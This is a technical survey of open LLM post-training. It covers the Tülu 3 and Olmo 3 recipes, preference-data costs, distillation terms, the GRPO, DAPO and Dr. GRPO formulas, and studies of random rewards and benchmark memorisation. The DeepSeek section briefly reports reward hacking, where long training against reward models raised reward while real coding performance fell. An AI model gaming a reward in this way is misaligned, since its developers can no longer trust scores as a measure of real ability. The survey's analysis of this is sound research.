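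Tülu 3 lost its lead over Meta's assistants on the unseen tests, averaging 34.2 to Meta's 36.4 at 8 billion weights and 47.2 to 51.3 at 70 billion. Meta may have used some of those tests during its own development, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Tülu 3. But the Tülu 3 team also found signs that it had tuned its models too closely to its development tests. The smaller model scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 24.3 on a new test with the same structure and different instructions, and Meta's model had a similar drop. On an unseen mathematics test, Tülu 3 often formatted its answers in the style of the MATH dataset, which caused scoring errors.

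Lambert and colleagues also published what they had tried and dropped:

- **Online DPO**, in which the model writes new pairs during training and a reward model labels them, gave little or no gain on GSM8K and made MATH worse.
- **Rejection sampling**, in which a judge picks the best of several new answers for another round of training, improved scores too little to justify the computing time. Public models were often poor at picking the best answer.
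- **PPO with a reward model** scored slightly below DPO and used about 14 times as much computing time, though the team did not tune the reward model.
- **New preference pairs for mathematics and code** failed to improve either skill.
- **More pairs from the same prompts** did not help either. Recombining UltraFeedback's answers to make 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000 left the average about the same, whereas adding new prompts raised it.

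Journals and conferences rarely reward negative results like these, but the results can save another group weeks of computing. The evidence is weaker than it looks in a list, because the team tried most of the abandoned methods only briefly.

### What Olmo 3 changed

Tülu 3 depended on a base model whose pretraining data Meta had not disclosed. Ai2 then applied the recipe to its own base models, whose pretraining data it had disclosed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an intermediate step, in which Ai2 adapted Tülu 3's methods to its OLMo 2 models with more permissively licensed data and a longer RLVR stage.

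*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, along with checkpoints from every stage, the training data, code and logs. The release includes 9 trillion tokens of cleaned pretraining text, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for groups with less computing power. The main versions are Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. A third version, RL-Zero, is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so researchers can study how pretraining data affects that stage.

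The documentation includes details that outsiders could hardly have guessed. The team made the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think by taking a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. They also deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in a late stage of pretraining, so someone who studied only the finished model could easily credit SFT with abilities that the base model had already started to learn.

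The Think models keep Tülu 3's three stages but change what goes into each. For the smaller model, SFT used about 2.27 million examples, most with long reasoning written by other models. RL used roughly 100,000 prompts and an algorithm based on GRPO instead of PPO. RL also covered coding and general chat, where another language model scored answers that no program could check.

The DPO stage followed the approach of Geng and colleagues. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made Olmo 3 worse. The team then paired answers from the 32B model with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO on 200,000 such pairs, again without a judge.

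| Test (Olmo 3 Think 7B) | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

These scores are averages of three test runs. On these tests, DPO helped most with coding and chat, while RL helped most with following precise instructions and logic. RL contributed far more than it had in Tülu 3, but the base model, data and algorithm had all changed, so the comparison doesn't show why.

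After the first release, the team extended its best RL run on the 32-billion-weight model from 750 to 2,300 steps, which took 21 days on 224 GPUs, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Performance kept improving and had not levelled off by the end of the run. The new model beat Qwen3 32B on AIME 2025, 78.1 to 70.9, but trailed it on GPQA, 57.5 to 67.3.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the original 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training accounted for about nine of those days. The cost estimate excludes all salaries and the earlier experiments on smaller models that the team used to work out the recipe.

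### Missing human preferences

The largest gap in public knowledge of post-training concerns human preference data, and neither release fills it. Ai2 bought no human data for Tülu 3, and the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think came entirely from Qwen models. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model had come with its full human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. Lambert makes a slightly weaker claim in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture based on the book, saying that "very few" have.

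The instructions for annotators are even harder to find. They are many pages long and tell people how to rank answers when, for instance, the more helpful one is less truthful. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy. Without the instructions, a researcher who finds that annotators preferred long answers can't tell whether the company asked for detail or the annotators liked it. Outsiders also can't check whether a finished model meets the standards its developer gave the annotators.

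Commercial contracts partly explain the secrecy. Companies usually buy preference data from specialist vendors, whose default terms often forbid publication. In a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer may throw out much of the early work. The answers being compared normally come from the buyer's own model, because preference training works best on answers like those the model already writes. Published data would therefore be less useful to others than the price suggests, but they would still show what people preferred and why.

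The main exception is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, from the team behind its open Nemotron models. HelpSteer2-Preference supplements a set of human ratings with direct comparisons between answers, and HelpSteer3-Preference contains human comparisons across a range of tasks and languages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists them as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

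Tülu 3's developers left HelpSteer2 out of their final mix because its prompts drew on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had posted without agreeing to have them used in training. HelpSteer2 also did worse than the team's own mix in a trial on the 8-billion-weight model. Scores improved when the team kept HelpSteer2's prompts but had newer models write the answers and GPT-4o judge them. The improvement isn't good evidence that GPT-4o's judgements are better than people's, because the answers also changed.

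Human preference data is also expensive. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert roughly estimated total post-training costs, mainly from staff numbers and data prices. These estimates did not come from Meta.

| Model | Estimated cost of post-training | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (early 2023) | Far below $1 million | Instruction tuning only |
| Llama 2 (mid-2023) | $10–20 million | 1.4 million preference pairs, reinforcement learning, safety work |
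| Llama 3.1 (mid-2024) | Over $50 million | Similar preference data, larger models, a team of about 200 |
| Tülu 3 (late 2024) | Over $1 million | No purchased human data |

Lambert also estimated that one human preference costs $5 to $20. At that rate, Llama 2's pairs alone would have cost $7 million to $28 million, which is broadly consistent with the estimate in the table. The estimate for Llama 3.1 is much less certain, and Lambert said the true cost could be far higher.

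### Answers and grades from closed models

By the same account, AI feedback costs less than a cent per sample, which explains much of how open preference data came to be made. Human labels for the 271,409 pairs in Tülu 3's smaller set would have cost between $1.4 million and $5.4 million, and Ai2 used GPT-4o instead. The grades in UltraFeedback also came from a closed model, GPT-4. Much of what researchers know about preference optimisation on open models is therefore about how well those models learn to give answers that OpenAI's models rate highly.

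Researchers may find it easy to stop depending on closed models as judges. Lambert and colleagues had five models grade the same 10,000 sets of answers from UltraFeedback and trained a model on each judge's grades. The model trained on GPT-4o's grades scored 57.3 on average, compared with 57.2 for the one trained on grades from the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 for the one trained on grades from Llama 3.1 70B. The team chose GPT-4o because it was convenient, fast and cheap. An open-weight judge would also avoid the versioning problem.

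Developers took longer to replace the closed models they used to generate training answers. Olmo 3's developers took most of their reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both open-weight models, and used the closed GPT-4.1 to write tests for code. They had to filter out generated examples that named another developer, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

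Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and OpenAI's terms of service restrict it for anyone building a competing model. Interconnects reported at the start of 2025 that researchers had become less worried about breaking these terms, and described distillation from strong models as common practice and a fundamental part of successful post-training. Its report does not settle whether researchers are entitled to do this.

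Developers have a reasonable commercial case for the restriction. If post-training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, a competitor who trains on its answers can get part of the benefit for the price of the API calls. A developer that can't prevent this has less reason to pay for good data or to let users see its model's full reasoning.

But a broad restriction also threatens research that does the developer little harm. A university group that asks GPT-4o to compare two answers learns only which one the model rates higher, much less than a rival could learn from millions of complete solutions. The rule is also hard to apply to published datasets, because someone who downloads UltraFeedback may never have accepted OpenAI's terms. A rule that allowed grading but limited large-scale copying would protect most of the developer's commercial interest without restricting most academic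 work.

Open-weight teachers avoid some of this dispute, depending on their licences. In the October 2026 lecture on open models, Lambert listed DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen under Apache 2.0, both of which let people use, modify and sell the models. Other developers attach conditions. Meta requires models derived from Llama 4 to have "Llama" in their names, and companies that run Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open as a service need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

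A permissive licence for a teacher model doesn't make its training public. Ai2 published every reasoning example that Olmo 3 learned from, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models wrote those examples, have not published the data that trained their models to do so.

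## Reinforcement learning methods after the release of DeepSeek-R1

Ai2 based Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, about a year before it released R1. Outside researchers had difficulty matching R1's results, and their attempts led them to find flaws in GRPO and to disagree about what this kind of training achieves.

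### How GRPO works

PPO uses a network called the value model to estimate the expected reward at each token. The value model is usually about as large as the language model. It is also hard to train, because the reward comes only at the end of an answer and a partial solution gives little indication of whether the full answer will succeed. GRPO has no value model and instead estimates the expected reward by averaging the rewards of several answers to the same question.

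Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each question. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1.
2. Each answer receives a reward *r*. DeepSeekMath's rewards came from a trained reward model. For R1's mathematics problems, a program gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.
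4. The optimiser makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the others less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If four of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

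Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any mistaken steps in a correct solution. DeepSeekMath also tested rewards for each step of a solution, which worked better on a small model but required a reward model that could grade steps.

To decide how far to move each token, the software computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that wrote the answer. It then maximises

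min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A* ) − β [ π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 ]

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. With ε at 0.2, consider a token from one of the two correct answers that has become 1.3 times as probable. The unclipped product is 2.25 and the clipped one is 2.08. The minimum is 2.08, and it stays there however much further ρ rises, so the batch stops pushing the token up. For a token in a wrong answer, the downward push stops once ρ falls below 0.8.

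The bracketed term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. For example, if training has doubled the probability, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19.

DeepSeekMath applied GRPO to a model already trained with SFT, using about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not used in this stage.

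GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly practical. DeepSeek later compared the two on MATH and found that PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its default value but nearly matched GRPO after tuning. GRPO saves the memory PPO needs for its value model and the time spent tuning it.

### What DeepSeek released, and what it withheld

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero (an experimental version) and six smaller models, along with a report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 and R1-Zero both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for each token.

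DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test whether a base model could learn to reason without supervised fine-tuning. It used a short template that required the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second. The rewards came from rules that checked the answer and the format. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning problems because a model trained for a long time tends to find answers that score well without being good. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

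To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. The table shows scores after each stage.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| SFT on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
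| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored barely higher on AIME than R1-Zero, so the extra stages mainly improved instruction-following and chat. The last stage used reward models for general requests, but only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek had found that with longer training with them, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

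The six smaller models are Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples without any reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek trained the same base model directly with reinforcement learning. For a model of this size, imitating a stronger model's reasoning therefore worked much better than reinforcement learning, though the stronger model had to be trained first.

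DeepSeek did not release the training data or code. Its report, which the company has revised since January 2025, gives the number of questions of each kind, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, but not the questions themselves. According to the report, training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude the pretraining of the base model and preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

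OpenAI published no weights, training algorithm or data for o1, the reasoning model it released in 2024, so outsiders had much less to work with than they did for R1. The two models performed similarly on AIME 2024, where R1 scored 79.8 per cent and o1 scored 79.2. *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, criticises both OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report for concealing key technical details. The criticism is fair, but a researcher who doubted DeepSeek's account could test it against a named base model, a formula and a finished checkpoint.

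### Attempts to reproduce the training

Hugging Face started Open-R1 to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had withheld. Other groups ran smaller versions of the R1-Zero experiment, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes some of them. One of them, SimpleRL-Zoo, applied GRPO to Llama 3.1 8B and to Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. It used questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and rewarded only correct answers. The trained models did better than their base models on a first attempt, so R1-Zero's central claim, that reinforcement learning can improve a base model's reasoning without SFT, also held for much smaller models.

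Outside mathematics, replications were less likely to start from a base model. Code-R1, for example, trained a finished Qwen2.5 assistant with 7 billion weights on 12,000 programming problems for 832 steps. Yue and colleagues say that open projects on coding and images usually start from assistants because training from a base model is unstable and less effective in those areas. Most of the projects also used Qwen models, whose undisclosed training data makes some of the results hard to interpret.

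The costs varied enormously. R1-V, a project on images, advertised a cost of less than $3. Ai2's extended run for Olmo 3.1 Think comes to about 113,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 101,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero, a much larger model. A university group can afford to check that the method works, but not to run it for as long as DeepSeek did.

### DAPO

The team behind *DAPO* tried to match a specific result, DeepSeek's 47 per cent on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B. Its first run with ordinary GRPO reached only 30. The team noted that other groups had had similar trouble and suspected that DeepSeek's report left out important details. It then added five changes one after another:

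| Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper limit for clipping | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + only questions with mixed results | 50 |

The resulting algorithm, also called DAPO, maximises

(1 / total tokens) Σ_i Σ_t min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) *A* )

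where the sums run over all the answers in a group and all their tokens. The team removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model, because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, to keep the model's answers varied. In the early runs, the answers to a question soon became nearly identical, which left little to learn from. The usual limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones, even when the rare tokens lead to correct answers. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1.

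DeepSeek's revised report suggests that clipping was part of the problem. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which lets a token become 11 times as probable before clipping applies. It also warns that a low value stops the model from learning from many tokens. The report doesn't give ε for the run on Qwen2.5-32B, so it's unclear how much of the 17-point gap clipping explains.

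Weighting tokens equally addresses the same kind of averaging problem that the Tülu 3 team found in its SFT software. In GRPO, that averaging penalizes long answers full of repetition or gibberish too weakly.

The last change, dynamic sampling, produced the largest gain. As a model improves, there are more questions for which every answer in the sampled group is correct, and the answers in these groups all have an advantage of zero. DAPO discards these groups, along with those in which every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with both correct and incorrect answers.

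The final score of 50 beat DeepSeek's with half as many updates, though the number of updates understates the computing used, because dynamic sampling also generates answers that it discards. The individual gains in the table are less certain than the total, because the effect of each change may depend on the order in which the team added them. The team ran the AIME test 32 times for each score, which reduces the noise in the test but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ, so gains of one or two points may be due to chance.

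The results may also depend on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model on the same 2,000 mathematics problems with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and found only slight differences. None of the six runs used the drift penalty, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of removing it. DAPO's changes to GRPO probably matter most in long runs with long answers, where a loss of variety has time to build up.

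The team released its code and 17,000 training questions, which it had rewritten so that every answer is a whole number, which is easy to check. Outsiders could therefore examine this result more closely than the DeepSeek result it was meant to match.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler repair in March 2025. Their version, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes two divisions from the formula. The advantage becomes

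*A* = *r* − mean

and the sum over an answer's tokens is no longer divided by that answer's own length.

In the earlier example, with two correct answers out of eight, Dr. GRPO gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. With four correct, it gives +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −1. The difference is largest when nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. If only one of the eight is correct, GRPO gives it +2.65 and Dr. GRPO gives it +0.875, so dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples that answer's influence. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same factor for groups of eight and finds that it can reach about 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

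*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that GRPO therefore gives most emphasis to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, and little to those it gets right about half the time. This is true of a single answer that differs from the rest of its group, but not of the group as a whole. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the GRPO advantages add up to 5.3 when one answer is correct and to 8 when four are. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and its totals are 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the total weight of a group with one correct answer from 44 to 66 per cent of that of a group with four.

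GRPO's division by length spreads the penalty for a wrong answer across its tokens, so longer wrong answers are penalised less per token. A penalty of −0.58 comes to −0.0058 per token in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. Growing answers are therefore not always a sign of better reasoning, although DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's growing answers as one. Removing the division makes the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times as large, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. Dividing every answer's loss by the same constant restores the scale without favouring any length.

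The standard deviation also connects Dr. GRPO with DAPO, as the title of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) suggests. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO skips that division, and DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups where it is zero.

The evidence for how much Dr. GRPO improves accuracy is weaker than the case for its formula. Yue and colleagues tested Oat-Zero-7B, a model from Liu's group, and found that it scored far higher than its base model on AIME 2024 with a single attempt. But that gain comes from the whole training run, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it is due to removing the two divisions. *What Broke & Why* recommends the change more narrowly, for cases where answers keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

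### Whether the training adds abilities

DeepSeek described R1-Zero as developing new ways of solving problems. Yue and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, argued that this kind of reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at solving problems its base model could already solve. They based this on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

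A hypothetical example with two problems shows why the number of attempts, *k*, matters. The base model solves the first problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

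Yue and colleagues compared base models with the SimpleRL-Zoo versions, Oat-Zero-7B and the DAPO model on mathematics problems. On every benchmark they tried, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The same thing happened with code and with problems that included images. When the group did its own training, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent with one attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

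DeepSeek's researchers had seen a milder form of this a year before R1. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made a model's most frequent answer correct more often but did not improve pass@k. They concluded that training seemed to bring out correct answers the model could already produce rather than improve its fundamental capabilities.

A model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model had solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME, 5 of 6 did, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The coding results are stronger evidence, because a program is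 very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The group also found that the base model might have written the trained model's solutions itself, since it gave them probabilities as high as those of its own more typical answers, though this test used only two AIME problems. Among 2,048 base-model attempts at the hardest problems, the group found long solutions in which the model went back and checked its work, so R1-Zero's "wait" probably did not originate in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's revised report similarly says that pretraining on mathematics and code lets the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones.

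By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion weights beat its base model however many attempts each was given, presumably because it had learned from reasoning that the base model would not have produced. This fits DeepSeek's finding that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a model with 32 billion weights.

The results are convincing for the models tested, but they don't establish a limit on the method. Many of those models had trained on GSM8K and MATH, which contain few problems that a good base model can't already solve. In their own runs, Yue and colleagues found that raising the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k, though the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. They left open whether much longer training would change the outcome. Later in 2025, NVIDIA researchers working on a project called ProRL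 reported that prolonged training can extend what a model can solve.

Short GRPO runs might fail to extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model because they rarely produce correct answers to hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a correct one. The other 98.4 per cent of the time, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training on easier problems first could raise the success rate until the harder ones begin to produce useful groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) takes this side of the dispute, and its title restates Yue and colleagues' question as a claim.

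The two sides also define ability differently. Someone who asks a question once gains little from a base model that would get it right on the 800th attempt, especially if nobody can tell which attempt is correct. Greater reliability on single steps can also look like a new ability on longer problems. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 24. The first model would almost certainly fail all 1,024 attempts in a test, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues the second would have a new ability, even though training had only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

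Outsiders can now test whether step-by-step gains carry over to longer problems in this way. Ai2 has published checkpoints of its larger Think model from before reinforcement learning, after the original run, and after the extended run. The scores it reported measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether the gains carry over. Running pass@k on the three checkpoints would require sampling many answers but no further training.

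## How undisclosed training data can mislead outside experiments

Most outside attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 used Qwen2.5 models, which came without their pretraining data, so researchers couldn't check what the models had already learned. A base model may have memorised the test problems, or it may already show a useful behaviour that almost any further training would strengthen. In either case, its score can rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with the method being tested.

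### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. They trained it five times with GRPO on the same problems, changing only the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 rather than 0. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, on which the model scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

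| Reward | Which answers earned 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

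Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. On AIME 2024 they added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards.

The results were very different outside the Qwen family. Two Olmo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that use very little supervision. One rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, and the other trains on a single solved problem. Both did about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models, but often produced no gain on the other models. A researcher who tested either method only on Qwen could easily have concluded that it worked in general.

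### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behaviour they called code reasoning. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. Even so, 60.9 per cent of the answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6 per cent.

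The model might simply have used code on easier problems, so the group also made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

But code reasoning can't be the whole explanation. When the group rewarded the right format only in answers without Python, the gain disappeared. When it rewarded incorrect answers only if they contained no Python, however, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before and still improved on harder tests, though by less. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also strengthened other habits, such as avoiding repetition. Many of the incorrect labels were also close to the true answers, so training on them may have rewarded mostly sound reasoning.

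With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Correct rewards therefore seem to have taught it something that random rewards did not.

### Why random rewards do not cancel out

Random rewards should push each token up and down equally often. Rewarding many correct answers doesn't help the model, because GRPO centres each group's rewards on zero and so penalises correct answers just as often.

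Clipping breaks this balance. With ε at 0.2, once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20 per cent from its starting value, clipping removes any push further from that value and keeps only the pushes back towards it.

A token whose probability starts at 0.5 can pass either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so clipping can push it back up or down. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, and clipping can only push it up. Over many updates, random rewards therefore tend to make the model's most probable choices even more probable, which raises the score if those choices lead to good answers.

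To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in some runs and, in others, chose batch sizes that allowed only one update per batch, so that no token could reach a clipping limit. Neither version gave a reliable gain. But training without clipping was very unstable, and some runs improved by chance, which makes the test less clear-cut. In a February 2026 revision, they made clipping their main explanation and presented code reasoning as one example of what it can amplify.

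### Test problems in the training data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested their suspicion that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
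| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. In one case Wu and colleagues supplied only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B filled in the rest of the question, about when 2^24 is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having seen the problem. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on the two tests published after its release, which also fits memorisation.

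Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have memorised. A program generated arithmetic expressions from fractions, squares, cubes and whole numbers up to 100. Because exact answers often have many decimal places, the reward gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the true answer (the full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero). If the true answer is 8,586 and the model outputs 8,586.5, it gets about 0.75.

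With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on expressions with 5 and 10 steps and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding the reverse of correctness quickly ruined performance.

Wu and colleagues concluded that memorisation, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains from random rewards. The partial-problem test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't establish that memorisation caused the gains. Its problems are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 in type and scoring. Random rewards might fail on long calculations even if they had strengthened a real problem-solving habit.

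### Code or memory

Both groups think that random rewards bring out something the model learned in pretraining, and both point to clipping as the mechanism. They disagree about what the model learned, with Shao and colleagues emphasising a way of working and Wu and colleagues emphasising stored answers.

Some evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned a way of working through problems and didn't just memorize answers. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of the old answers can't explain. But when they rewrote such problems with a different story, the model stopped using code.

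Results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, partly support Wu and colleagues. Correct rewards clearly did better there, while the other rewards changed scores by anywhere from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. But the test has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

The two explanations may overlap. When Wu and colleagues inspected Qwen's answers to incomplete problems, they found valid Python that the model had not run. If the pretraining data contained test problems with worked solutions in Python, encouraging the model to write code could also help it recall the answers. Outsiders can't settle this without Alibaba's training data.

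Later papers have not resolved the dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The paper also states that none of its training problems were used to train Qwen2.5-Math, because they are absent from the sources Alibaba listed. But Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test problems, so this doesn't answer it.

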